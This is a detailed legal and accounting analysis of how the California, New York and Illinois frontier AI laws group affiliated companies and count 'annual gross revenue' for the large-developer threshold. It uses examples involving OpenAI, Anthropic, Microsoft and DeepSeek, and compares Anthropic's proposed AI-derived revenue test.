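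A fixed 25 percent test would also be awkward here because Microsoft's entire revenue could drop out of the sum without Microsoft selling any shares or losing any practical influence. If OpenAI sold enough new shares, Microsoft's stake could fall from 27 percent to 24 percent.

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are further from giving them control. According to court documents from 2025, Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seats. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money since then, so that figure is only a rough guide to Google's current share. Amazon had invested $8 billion by late 2024 and described its stake as a minority one, but did not publish a percentage. The California presumptions depend on voting securities, so a nonvoting stake would not trigger them, whatever its value.

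Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through notes that convert into shares. The SBA would treat the notes as already converted, while the FTC does not count convertible securities as a present right to vote. The state laws don't address the issue. Even if all the notes converted, Amazon would gain control only if the new shares came with enough votes, and a separate trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic large amounts of computing power, but the California banking rule would treat those sales as ordinary commercial contracts. On present evidence, neither company is likely to be an affiliate of Anthropic.

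**DeepSeek and High-Flyer.** Liang Wenfeng founded both the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for the lab's early work. Chinese company records from 2024 put his interest in DeepSeek at about 84 percent, mostly held through other entities, so he controls the lab through intermediaries. If he also controls High-Flyer, the two companies are under common control and their revenues are added together, even if neither owns a share in the other. In an FTC example, an individual and two otherwise separate corporations that the individual controls all belong to one group. It is uncertain how much of a hedge fund's income counts as revenue.

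A founder might try to keep two companies' revenue from being added together by putting one company in a relative's name. The FTC treats shares held by spouses and their minor children as held by each spouse. The SBA presumes that firms owned by close relatives are affiliated if the firms do business together. The state laws have no family rule, but New York and Illinois count a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, which could cover a couple who manage their companies together.

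Most venture investors hold minority stakes, but suppose a fund owns 55 percent of a lab with revenue of $20 million and 60 percent of a delivery company with revenue of $490 million. The two companies are under common control, so their revenue is added together. The total of $510 million fairly clearly makes the lab a large frontier developer, even though the lab has nothing to do with the delivery business and may not know how much that company sells.

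In some of its financing programs, the SBA does not treat an applicant company as affiliated with investors such as venture capital operating companies and pension plans. None of the three state legislatures included an exception for investors.

The grouping is less clear when one venture firm manages several funds. The firm usually makes the decisions for all of them, while outside investors supply most of the money. A test based on management power would put every majority-owned company in every fund into a single group. Under the FTC's test for partnerships, control instead requires a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the partnership dissolves. A firm that takes 20 percent of the profits would not meet that test, so the FTC would treat the funds as separate.

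### Group revenue and a single developer's computing

The affiliate rule applies only to revenue. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the compute threshold. It included the phrase "together with its affiliates" in the revenue test but not in this definition. One legal person must therefore meet the compute threshold before the group's revenue matters. A group with $50 billion in sales contains no large frontier developer if none of its companies is a frontier developer.

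This rule lets many big companies use advanced AI without entering either tier. In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson points out that a company with revenue above $500 million can license and customize another developer's model, because it did not use the computing power that trained the original. He expects this to become the usual practice. A commenter objected that the bill counts "computing for the original training run" along with later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes a frontier model might have to count both.

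Chilson has the better reading of the California text. The sentence the reader quoted is about how much computing power went into the model, but the definition of a frontier developer adds a separate condition about how much the person used. The Illinois General Assembly left that condition out and defined a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The reader's argument is somewhat stronger in Illinois, but the ordinary meaning of "trains" may not include a small amount of fine-tuning.

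A corporate group could try to use the same gap on purpose. Suppose it wants a model that takes 1.3 × 10^26 operations to train. Subsidiary A carries out the first 7 × 10^25 and transfers the weights to subsidiary B, which carries out the remaining 6 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither subsidiary exceeded it alone. On a literal reading of the California definition, neither is a frontier developer, so both would escape the basic duties, including incident reporting, as well as the heavier ones.

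This plan would probably fail. A parent that planned both stages and paid for the chips could itself be the person who "initiated the training" and intended to use all 1.3 × 10^26 operations. California's rule of liberal construction supports that reading. New York and Illinois could argue more directly that the two subsidiaries were a group acting in concert, which would make them a single person that used the full amount. The risk of a loophole is greatest if the parent left the planning to its subsidiaries in California, where the law lacks the phrase about acting in concert.

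Giving each subsidiary a different model to train helps the group much less. The compute threshold applies to each model separately, so ten models of 9 × 10^25 operations are all below it whether one company trains them or ten do. If the models are above the threshold, every subsidiary that trained one is a large frontier developer, because the whole group's revenue counts toward each subsidiary's total. Each would need its own safety framework and, in Illinois, its own yearly audit. The one advantage is that violations by different subsidiaries would arguably each count as a first violation, which carries a lower maximum penalty in New York and Illinois.

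An affiliate's revenue counts toward the threshold, but the affiliate does not take on the developer's duties. In the earlier example, the lab with $30 million in revenue has to publish the framework and pay any penalty. Its parent, with $480 million, has no duty under the act unless it is also a frontier developer.

This can cause trouble when the lab trains a model and its parent sells it. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to "a third party". If the parent is not a third party, the lab could say that it only passed the model along inside the group, and the parent could say that it sold the model but never trained one. The sensible answer is that the lab made the model available to customers through its parent, but the definition of "deploy" does not mention affiliates.

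A large company can also have an independent lab do the training. Chilson notes that thresholds of this kind can favor large buyers who outsource the regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. If a retailer with revenue of $2 billion orders a frontier model from an unrelated lab with revenue of $40 million, the lab is a frontier developer with only the basic duties, because the revenue of a customer isn't added to its own. Under the SBA's rules, a lab that earned at least 70 percent of its receipts from one customer over three years could be that customer's affiliate, but the state laws have no test for economic dependence. However, if the retailer commissions the training run and pays for the computing, the state could argue that the retailer initiated the training and is the frontier developer itself.

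## What counts as annual gross revenue

Once a developer knows which companies are in its group, it has to add up their "annual gross revenues". None of the three laws defines that phrase or the word "revenue", although California's SB 53 defines twelve terms, the Illinois law fifteen and the New York law sixteen.

The omission matters for a group near the threshold, but not for one that sells tens of billions of dollars a year. A company near the threshold can report $450 million or $600 million in revenue for the same year, depending on how it counts sales through a partner.

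### What the phrase leaves open

"Gross" normally means before deductions. A lab clearly cannot deduct its own costs, such as salaries and computing, so a lab with sales of $550 million and costs of $2 billion has gross revenues of $550 million. It is less clear whether a lab can deduct refunds, discounts, and the share that a sales partner keeps.

"Revenues" could mean the figure in a company's accounts, which is roughly what it earned by delivering goods and services to customers during the year. It could also mean something closer to "gross receipts", a tax term for nearly everything a company takes in, including interest and rent.

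The choice also affects when a payment counts. Suppose a lab earns $420 million in a calendar year from existing customers, and on December 1 a new customer pays $120 million in advance for a year of access. The lab's accounts for that year include only one month of the new contract, or $10 million, so its revenue is $430 million. If the law counted cash received, the total would be $540 million. Lawmakers wrote "revenues" and not "receipts", so the accounting figure, which is also the one auditors check, is the more natural reading.

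New York's regulator, DIGIT, could settle these points because it has rulemaking authority, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). There seems to be no New York guidance yet on how to count revenue, although developers must register by January 1, 2027. When Governor Hochul announced the registration plan in September, she did not say which developers would have to register or how much they would owe, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). The statute does not list a revenue figure among the required contents of a disclosure statement, but DIGIT can require additional information.

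The definition could also affect how much a developer pays. New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering the law, but neither legislature specified the basis for those shares. If shares are based on revenue, the counting method matters even for companies far above the threshold. Suppose two developers split costs of $10 million. One has revenue of $2 billion, and the other has $2 billion if it counts partner sales in full or $1.5 billion if it doesn't. The second developer would owe $5 million if it counts those sales in full and about $4.3 million if it doesn't.

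### Sales through a partner

Many AI developers sell access to their models through cloud companies as well as directly. Suppose customers pay $600 million in a year to use a lab's model on a cloud company's platform. The cloud company keeps 25 percent, or $150 million, and passes $450 million to the lab. Under gross reporting, the lab books the full $600 million as revenue, which is above the revenue threshold, and treats the $150 million as a cost. Under net reporting, it books only $450 million, which is below the threshold.

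For US companies, the method depends on whether the company is the principal or an agent in the sale, not on the company's preference, under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's revenue standard, ASC 606. The principal controls the service before the customer receives it, while an agent only arranges for someone else to provide it. (Control of a service is separate from control of a company, which the affiliate rule covers.) A principal reports the whole price, and an agent reports its fee or commission.

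Control of an online service can be hard to identify, so the standard lists three signs of it. A company is more likely to be the principal if it is mainly responsible for providing what the customer was promised, bears the risk of unsold inventory, and can set the price. Inventory risk has little relevance to a model that a company can run as often as it likes, although a commitment to pay for computing capacity in advance might be roughly equivalent.

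If the lab runs the model, sets the price and handles complaints, while the cloud company only lists the product and sends the bills, the lab is probably the principal and reports $600 million. If the cloud company instead runs the model on its own servers, signs the contracts with customers and sets the price, it is probably the principal. The lab is then its supplier and reports the $450 million the cloud company paid it.

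Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, the lab may set the price while the cloud company runs the service, so accountants must use judgment.

The gap between customer spending and a lab's net revenue depends on the partner's share. If customers spend *S* and the partner keeps a fraction *c*, net revenue is *S* × (1 − *c*). A lab that sells only through partners therefore reaches $500 million in net revenue when customers spend $500 million ÷ (1 − *c*).

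| Partner keeps | Customer spending at which gross revenue reaches $500 million | Customer spending at which net revenue reaches $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $500 million | $556 million |
| 20 percent | $500 million | $625 million |
| 25 percent | $500 million | $667 million |
| 30 percent | $500 million | $714 million |
| 50 percent | $500 million | $1 billion |

Direct sales narrow the gap between the gross and net totals because no partner takes a share of them, but the two totals can still fall on opposite sides of the $500 million threshold. A lab with $300 million in direct sales and $240 million in partner sales has a gross total of $540 million. If partners keep 25 percent of the sales they make, its net total is $480 million.

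The question doesn't matter if the partner is an affiliate of the lab. The group then receives the customers' $600 million whichever company is the principal, and the 25 percent stays within the group.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic count partner sales

OpenAI and Anthropic have published or leaked revenue figures that were calculated differently. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. The next month Axios, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the figure at about $50 billion. According to its sources, someone had adjusted the September number upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November.

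Neither company's tier depends on this, but counting the same sales another way makes a difference of $20 billion, which is forty times the revenue threshold.

A 25 percent share also seems too low for OpenAI's partners. Suppose partner shares explain the whole gap between gross and net revenue. If partners kept 25 percent, customers would have spent $80 billion through them, more than OpenAI's entire gross total. Partners must then have kept at least 29 percent on average, and more since OpenAI also sells directly. A developer with the same ratio of gross to net revenue would cross the threshold on a gross basis with only about $357 million in net revenue.

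Both companies may be counting correctly, because their contracts with cloud companies may differ in ways that make one the principal and the other a supplier. These were also annualized figures for investors and the press, which a company can present in a form that its audited accounts would not use. An official applying the threshold to a smaller lab would need the lab's accounts and probably its partner contracts.

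The closest precedent in California law doesn't settle what counts as annual gross revenue. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to businesses with "annual gross revenues" above a set amount, and commenters asked the state's attorney general how a franchisor should calculate its revenue. A restaurant franchisor is much like a lab that licenses its model to a cloud company, because customers pay the franchisee, which pays the franchisor a royalty. According to JD Supra's summary, the attorney general replied that the question needed further analysis before it could be resolved by regulation.

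### Sales in other states and countries

The privacy act is much clearer on geography. The California Attorney General's *FSOR Appendix A*, which replies to public comments on the act's first regulations, lists ten comments asking whether the revenue threshold covers only California sales or worldwide sales. The attorney general replied that the act does not restrict the count to California sales, and that a regulation imposing such a limit would be inconsistent with the statute.

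This reasoning also applies to SB 53, because it relies on the absence of any limit in the text. SB 53 also shares two phrases with the amended privacy act, which covers a business that "had annual gross revenues in excess of" its threshold "in the preceding calendar year". The law firm Jackson Lewis says the privacy act's threshold has been $26.625 million since January 2025 and repeats that it is not limited to California revenue.

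New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, is more explicit about which revenue counts in its cybersecurity rule. The rule puts stricter duties on a tier of large financial companies. According to the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026), a company in this tier must have at least $20 million in annual revenue from New York operations. It must also have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue across all affiliates, "regardless of location". The department limited the $20 million test to in-state revenue, but the New York State Legislature put no such limit in the RAISE Act.

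Using a developer's sales in Texas or Japan to measure its size does not regulate those sales, though a developer could object that it does and that a state has no business doing so. SB 53 regulates what a developer publishes and reports, and its revenue test only determines how much the developer must publish and report.

Counting only local sales would also leave few, if any, companies in the upper tier. California produces roughly 14 percent of US economic output, so a company whose US sales are distributed the same way would need about $3.6 billion in US revenue to have $500 million in California. In Illinois, which has a much smaller economy, it would need several times more. A company could then count as large in one state but not in another, although the three legislatures mostly wanted their laws to match.

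### Sales between affiliates

A company's accounts include its sales to its parent and sister companies. Suppose a lab earns $80 million from outside customers and $150 million from services sold to its parent, which earns $380 million from its own customers. Adding the two companies' separate revenue figures gives $610 million, but the total is $460 million if sales within the group don't count.

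The three laws measure the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates collectively had." A developer could argue that "together with" already combines the companies, so "collectively" must mean something more: that the group counts as a single unit, which can't earn revenue by selling to itself. The state could reply that legal drafters often use two words where one would do, and that "gross" suggests a total with nothing subtracted.

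The developer has the better argument, mainly because adding up affiliates' separate revenues would count the same money more than once. A company with $200 million in sales to the public could split itself into three. If the first company sells its output to the second for $180 million, the second sells it to the third for $190 million, and the third sells it to the public for $200 million, their separate revenues add up to $570 million. That total would put the business above the threshold, though it has no more customers or money than before.

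A parent and its subsidiaries usually have consolidated financial statements, which combine their accounts and remove the sales between them. But two companies that belong to the same individual or investment fund may have no consolidated statements, even though the laws treat them as affiliates. A lab in that position would have to get the other company's accounts and subtract the sales between the two itself.

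When a lab has foreign affiliates, the group's revenue in dollars depends on the exchange rate. Suppose a lab has revenue of $50 million and its European parent has €400 million. At $1.10 to the euro the group has $490 million, and at $1.15 it has $510 million. None of the three legislatures specified an exchange rate. The average rate for the calendar year is the sensible choice because revenue comes in throughout the year, and companies generally use that rate in their accounts.

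### Investment, interest, grants and computing credits

Young labs often get far more money from investors than from customers. When a lab sells $5 billion of its own shares, the proceeds are capital rather than revenue under any ordinary definition. California's tax code excludes them even from "gross receipts".

Whether interest on that money should count is less clear. A lab that keeps $10 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns $400 million a year in interest. If it also has $120 million in sales, counting the interest would bring its revenue to $520 million. Accountants normally report a lab's interest separately from its revenue, while tax rules on gross receipts tend to include it. The accounting treatment seems better here, because lending money is not the lab's business. An affiliated bank's interest should count, however, because lending is its business and accountants treat the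 interest as revenue.

A hedge fund group, such as High-Flyer if it counts as an affiliate of DeepSeek, raises a similar problem. The fees a fund manager charges its investors are clearly revenue, but the proceeds from selling securities should not be. Otherwise, a fund that bought and sold the same $10 million of bonds fifty-one times a year would exceed $500 million in revenue even if it made no profit.

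Some labs pay for computing with shares. If a cloud company gives a lab $300 million in computing credits for stock of equal value, the lab has no revenue from the deal, because it sold shares rather than a service. The cloud company does have revenue, because it sold computing to a customer that paid in stock.

The answer changes if the lab gives the cloud company something it would otherwise sell. Suppose the lab lets the cloud company use its model in exchange for $90 million of credits. Under ASC 606, payment in kind counts at its fair value, so the lab has $90 million in revenue even though no cash changed hands. With another $430 million in ordinary sales, it would pass the threshold. If a single deal covers both shares and model access, the accountants have to divide the credits between the two.

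Whether a grant counts as revenue depends on what the giver gets in return. If a government agency pays a lab to build a system for the agency's own use, the payment is revenue from a sale. If the agency supports the lab's research without buying anything, a for-profit lab would not usually treat the money as revenue from customers. Nonprofits follow different rules and report donations and grants as revenue in both their accounts and their federal tax filings. A nonprofit lab with $600 million in donations and no sales could therefore be a large frontier developer, while a start-up with $600 million from investors would not be. This result is odd, but it is hard to avoid if a developer's accounts determine its revenue under the law.

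### How other laws settle these points

Lawmakers elsewhere have written many of the missing rules. The U.S. Small Business Administration counts a firm's receipts "from whatever source", including interest and dividends, but excludes sales between affiliates and taxes the firm collects for the government. It also lets certain agents, such as travel and real estate agents, exclude money they collect for someone else.

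The European Union's merger rules define "turnover" as sales from a company's ordinary activities, minus rebates, value-added tax and sales within the group. The European Commission's guidance adds that an intermediary's turnover may consist only of its commission. Turnover also includes government aid that the company itself receives and that is directly linked to the sale of its products or services.

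| Question | Three frontier AI laws | CCPA | SBA rules | EU merger rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sales outside the jurisdiction count? | No limit in the text | Yes, according to the attorney general | Yes | Yes for the worldwide test, no for a separate EU test |
| Do sales between affiliates count? | Not stated | Not stated | No | No |
| Does an intermediary count the full price? | Not stated | Not stated | Not if it is one of the listed kinds of agent | Often only its commission |
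| Do interest and dividends count? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Mainly for financial companies |

The EU merger rules combine worldwide and local turnover tests. Under the main test, the Commission reviews a merger if the companies have more than €5 billion in combined worldwide turnover and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. The worldwide figure shows that the deal is big, and the EU figures show that it concerns Europe. SB 53 has a $500 million revenue threshold but no local revenue test. New York's requirement that a model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state serves a similar purpose to the EU's local test.

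The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, borrows the merger definition of turnover but counts only turnover in the EU. A company meets its financial test with €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years, or with an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. (It must also offer the same platform service in at least three EU countries, and there are separate tests for the number of users.)

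ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did not meet the threshold for EU turnover but met the one for market value. It argued in court that most of its value came from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in July 2024, accepting that the group's worldwide value reflected its financial capacity. The reason for counting worldwide revenue under SB 53 is essentially the same, since money earned in Asia can pay for a safety team in San Francisco.

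### The reading a California court would probably reach

Any prediction about SB 53 has to be inferred from its text and related laws. A California court would start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then look at how the state uses them elsewhere. The California Attorney General took the same approach to another undefined phrase in the privacy act, "does business in the State of California", saying its meaning should come from "the plain language of the words and other California law".

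Under that approach, "annual gross revenues" most likely means the group's total worldwide revenue from customers outside the group, as recorded in its accounts, before subtracting costs.

The most secure part of this interpretation is that worldwide revenue counts. The text has no geographic limit, and a phrase reused from an existing statute usually keeps its existing interpretation. The attorney general's replies on the privacy act don't bind a court, especially on a different law, but a court would need a reason to depart from them, and there doesn't seem to be one in SB 53.

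It is nearly as likely that sales within the group are excluded. Excluding them fits the word "collectively" and matches ordinary consolidated accounts, and counting them would make a company's tier depend on how many subsidiaries it has. The privacy act offers less support for this reading. A commenter asked whether its thresholds apply to a single company or a whole group, and the attorney general replied only that the question depended on the facts and that the commenter should consult a lawyer.

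California courts can be quite literal about such words, though. In *Microsoft Corp. v. Franchise Tax Board*, a 2006 tax case, the California Supreme Court held that when Microsoft cashed in short-term investments, its "gross receipts" were the full amount it got back, including the money it had invested, not just the small profit. The court then let the tax agency use a different formula because the result was so distorted. The Legislature later wrote a definition that excludes most receipts of this kind. SB 53 has no provision for an alternative formula, so a court that started with a literal reading would have more trouble avoiding a distorted result. It could avoid the problem by pointing out that SB 53 refers to "revenues", not "receipts".

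The treatment of partner sales is the hardest to predict. A court would probably look at who the principal is, the test used in ASC 606. If the lab is the principal, the cloud company's $150 million is a selling cost, which the lab cannot subtract from gross revenues, just as it cannot subtract the salaries of its own sales staff. The attorney general could argue that "gross revenues" means gross reporting and that a court must construe the act liberally, so the lab in the earlier example would have $600 million whatever its contract with the cloud company. But "gross" has long meant "before expenses", and a lab that only supplies a cloud company never has a right to the customer's full payment.

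A court might still hold a lab to the revenue in its audited accounts. If those accounts show $600 million and the lab reports $450 million to the state, it will have to explain why it called itself the principal in its accounts but only a supplier in its report to the state. A figure from the press would be weaker evidence, because companies don't prepare such figures under ASC 606, but it would give the attorney general a good reason to ask for the accounts.

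## AI revenue or all revenue

The three state laws count all of a group's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. If a supermarket chain trains a frontier model, for example, all its grocery sales count. This is clearest in Illinois, where the Illinois General Assembly defined "artificial intelligence" in the same section of the act but did not use the term to limit the revenue test. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote New York's law, likewise defines an "artificial intelligence model" but does not limit the test to AI revenue.

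A narrower test would count only AI-derived revenue, the money a company earns from AI products and services. Anthropic proposed such a test in June 2026. It would exclude grocery sales and other revenue unrelated to AI, but many companies could not say with confidence how much of their revenue is AI-derived.

### The retailer and the specialist lab

Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in revenue last year, none of it from AI, starts training a frontier model for its own use. It becomes a large frontier developer the day training starts. A specialist lab with $400 million in revenue last year, all from selling access to its frontier models, does not qualify as large. The lab may have far more users and more experience with dangerous capabilities, but it has only the basic duties and is not subject to the main civil penalties.

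In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson calls the revenue threshold "untethered to AI activity". He cites the NAICS Association, a business-data company, which counted about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. They include banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. Any of them that built its own frontier model, rather than licensing one, would face SB 53's heaviest duties. Chilson concludes that the law discourages companies outside the AI industry from building their own models.

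He then concedes that these companies "will almost certainly license" a model whether or not the bill becomes law, because training one is so expensive and difficult. This removes most of the objection's force for now, because the 9,100 companies meet one condition of a two-part test and few of them are likely to meet the other.

The cost of compliance would also rarely determine whether a company trains a frontier model. If a training run costs $200 million and a compliance program costs $5 million a year, the first year of compliance adds 2.5 percent to the cost. Chilson's point would be stronger if computing got much cheaper. If a training run cost $10 million, many of the 9,100 companies could afford one, and a $5 million compliance program would be a serious deterrent.

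### Anthropic's narrower test

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a policy paper written mainly for the US federal government, proposes an alternative. Its duties would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the states' compute threshold. These developers must also either earn more than $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue" or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

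The $500 million threshold rises with inflation, although Anthropic names no price index or starting year. The states' figure is fixed, so it falls in real terms. At 3 percent annual inflation, $500 million in ten years would buy what about $372 million buys now.

Under Anthropic's test, the retailer with $2 billion in sales would have no AI-derived revenue and would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The specialist lab would still be below the revenue threshold, because all of its $400 million already counted as AI revenue. AI-derived revenue can't exceed total revenue, so switching from total to AI-derived revenue at the same dollar figure can only remove developers from the upper tier. Anthropic's proposal instead brings developers in through its spending test and its lower compute threshold.

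Anthropic does not define AI-derived revenue. It would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and the agency could presumably supply a definition. State law is a natural source for one, but the California text archived by AGORA defines an AI model as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That would cover spam filters and long-used search-ranking software, so revenue under this definition would be much larger than revenue from frontier models alone.

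The framework also has no affiliate rule. A group could train its models in one subsidiary and sell access to them through another. On a literal reading, the first subsidiary would have no AI revenue from customers, and the second would have developed no models. The first would meet the spending test only if its research cost more than $1 billion a year. The three state laws avoid this problem by adding the two companies' revenue together.

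Under Anthropic's proposal, a company's AI business would help determine whether the law applies to it, but civil penalties would "scale with global annual revenue", including revenue from outside AI.

### Advertising

Suppose an online advertising company earns $6.6 billion a year. It has trained a frontier model that chooses which ads to show, and it estimates from tests that its revenue would be $6 billion without the model. The company sells no AI products. If AI-derived revenue means revenue from selling AI products, the company has none. If it means revenue that AI causes, the company has $600 million, which is above Anthropic's threshold. If it means revenue from any product that uses AI, all $6.6 billion counts.

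The $600 million figure seems closest to the ordinary meaning of "derived", but it depends on an experiment that the company designs. The company could turn the model off for a random sample of users and measure how much less advertisers spend on them. If it gave those users last year's smaller model instead of no model, the difference might be only $150 million. Both comparisons are reasonable, but only the first puts the company over the threshold.

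Outsiders would have little to check a company's figure for its AI revenue against. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators for the year to June 2026, has a single line for search advertising that combines the Bing search engine, the consumer version of the Copilot chatbot, a news service and a web browser. Revenue on that line grew by $1.3 billion in a year, to $15.2 billion, and the table does not show how much of the growth came from AI. If a company had only this business, attributing half of the growth to AI would give it about $650 million in AI revenue, and attributing a third would give it about $430 million.

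Revenue from ads inside a chatbot is a little easier to classify as AI revenue, because users come for the AI. But the advertiser is still buying users' attention, as it would on a news page.

### Office software and cloud computing

When a company sells an office suite with an AI assistant included, customers pay a single price for the AI, word processing and email. Suppose the suite alone costs $30 a month, the assistant alone costs $20, and the bundle costs $40. If three million people buy the bundle, it brings in $1.44 billion a year.

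| Way of finding the AI share | AI-derived revenue | Above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the $40 in proportion to the separate prices | $576 million | Yes |
| Count only the extra $10 that customers pay for the assistant | $360 million | No |
| Count the whole bundle, because it contains AI | $1.44 billion | Yes |

The proportional method is the most defensible, since the US revenue standard, ASC 606, generally uses it to divide the price of a bundle. The method works well if the company sells both products separately. If the company sells the assistant only in the bundle, it has to estimate a separate price. An estimate of $15 instead of $20 would reduce the assistant's share to $480 million and put the company below the threshold.

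Large companies already make such estimates. Microsoft divides revenue from some contracts among its business segments using actual prices, separate prices, or estimated costs plus a profit margin. Its auditor, Deloitte, said estimating separate prices was one of the judgments that made revenue an especially difficult part of the audit. An AI-derived revenue test is therefore workable, but it would make a developer's tier depend on one of the less certain numbers in its accounts.

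Microsoft would clearly pass the revenue threshold even if only AI revenue counted. On an earnings call in July, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid seats for the business version of Copilot. It gave no dollar figure, but at an assumed average price of $20 per seat a month, they would bring in $7.2 billion a year. The annual report includes that revenue in a $102 billion line for business software and doesn't separate it from email, video calls and security products.

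In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that its "AI business" had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion. The audited product table in its annual report has ten lines, none of them for AI, so a regulator could not find the figure there but could ask Microsoft how it arrived at it.

Companies can also change what they disclose. By October 2025, Microsoft had stopped publishing how much AI contributed to the growth of Azure, its cloud business, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyzes the company. A year later, Microsoft reported Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time, at $33.2 billion, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much revenue came from AI, because Azure also sells ordinary storage and computing.

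New ways of selling AI have mixed effects on how easily AI revenue can be measured. Microsoft's E7 suite combines Copilot with existing business software and tools for managing AI agents, which makes the AI share harder to isolate. But Microsoft has also started charging by use for some AI tools, including its coding assistant, and those bills give a regulator a fairly clear figure for AI revenue.

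Another problem is whether the rent AI labs pay for computers counts as AI-derived revenue. Microsoft's cloud revenue was $214 billion for the year, and just over 10 percent of it, more than $21 billion, came from frontier model companies. The AI boom drives that spending, but much of it is for computing power, which Microsoft also rents to banks and airlines. If this rent counts, a cloud company that trained one large model and sold no AI of its own could exceed the threshold because of what its AI customers pay it.

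### Free model weights

Some developers publish their model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. They may earn nothing from it directly but still benefit in other parts of their business. Suppose a chip company sells $3 billion of chips a year and gives away a frontier model that runs best on them. The free model helps sell the chips, and many customers buy them to run AI. The company's AI-derived revenue is either zero or $3 billion, depending on whether a chip counts as an AI product. This question doesn't arise under the state laws, because they count all $3 billion.

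Other companies may make money from a free model too. If cloud companies earn $700 million a year by running it for customers and owe its developer nothing, none of that is the developer's revenue. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI models, offers more than 11,000 models, many from other developers. Microsoft reported that Foundry's revenue more than doubled in a year, but didn't say how much it was or which models it came from.

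A test based on total revenue also has a gap. It covers the chip company but misses an independent lab that is funded by investors and gives its models away. This omission matters because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

### What the spending test adds

Anthropic's alternative condition, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, is meant to reach developers such as a start-up that has $40 million in sales but spends $1.5 billion on research. The condition also matters for advertising companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies the framework would reach, and adds Meta only "potentially". Meta earns nearly all its revenue from ads, so how much of it counts as AI-derived is debatable. But its total research budget is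 tens of billions of dollars a year, so it very likely passes the spending test.

The test does not cover developers with smaller budgets. The specialist lab with $400 million in revenue would be exempt if it spent $900 million on research, and the retailer would be exempt if its model cost $300 million.

Anthropic doesn't define AI research and development either, so it's unclear whether the term covers only work on new models or also the work of engineers who put a model into a product. Company accounts may not separate the two. Microsoft spreads its operating expenses for "AI infrastructure and training" across its business segments, generally in proportion to their gross margins. Its table of segment results doesn't separate AI spending from other operating expenses.

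The treatment of chips could matter even more. If a lab rents $1.2 billion of computing for research in one year, its accounts will normally show the whole amount as an expense that year. If it buys $1.2 billion of chips that last five years, its accounts will show an expense of about $240 million a year. Anthropic's 2025 proposal also counted capital spending, which would have covered the purchase, but the 2026 version mentions only research and development. A regulator could argue that a company "spends" $1.2 billion when it pays for the chips, whatever its accounts show, but it would be better to write that into the rule.

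A company could also try to stay below $1 billion by reclassifying research as product engineering. US tax law discourages this somewhat, because companies can claim a credit for research costs. A developer that claimed $1.3 billion of AI research on its tax return would find it hard to justify reporting $900 million to a safety regulator.

### Choosing between the two measures

The table applies both tests to the examples, with assumed research budgets where needed. It assumes that every developer has trained a model above the compute threshold.

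| Developer | Total revenue | AI-derived revenue | AI research spending | Large under the state laws? | Covered by Anthropic's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist lab | $400 million | $400 million | $900 million | No | No |
| Retailer with a model for its own use | $2 billion | None | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Advertising company | $6.6 billion | None, $600 million or $6.6 billion | $800 million | Yes | Depends on the definition |
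| Office software company | $1.44 billion | $360 million to $1.44 billion | $500 million | Yes | Depends on the method |
| Start-up with large investors | $40 million | $40 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |

SB 53 favors definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that a developer can apply before it trains a model. Total revenue meets each of these criteria better than AI-derived revenue does. Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion is one line in its audited accounts, and a private company's auditor can confirm the equivalent figure. Total revenue has some uncertainties, such as how to count sales through partners, but AI-derived revenue has the same uncertainties and also requires deciding how much of a product's revenue comes from AI.

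AI-derived revenue is also easier to manipulate than total revenue. The office software company could cut the assistant's separate price from $20 to $15, raise the suite's from $30 to $35, and leave the bundle at $40. Bundle customers would pay the same and total revenue wouldn't change, but the assistant's proportional share would fall from $576 million to $432 million. But a company that wants investors to see it as a leader in AI has a reason to report a large AI business, and it would then have some trouble explaining a much smaller figure to a regulator.

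The main argument for counting only AI-derived revenue is that it fits the regulated activity better. Revenue from surgery wouldn't subject a hospital system to the heaviest duties, and a bank and a lab with similar AI businesses would be treated more equally. This is an advantage, but the state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, and the compute threshold already measures training. AI-derived revenue measures how much AI a company sells. A company that uses a powerful model only internally sells no AI, yet the state laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

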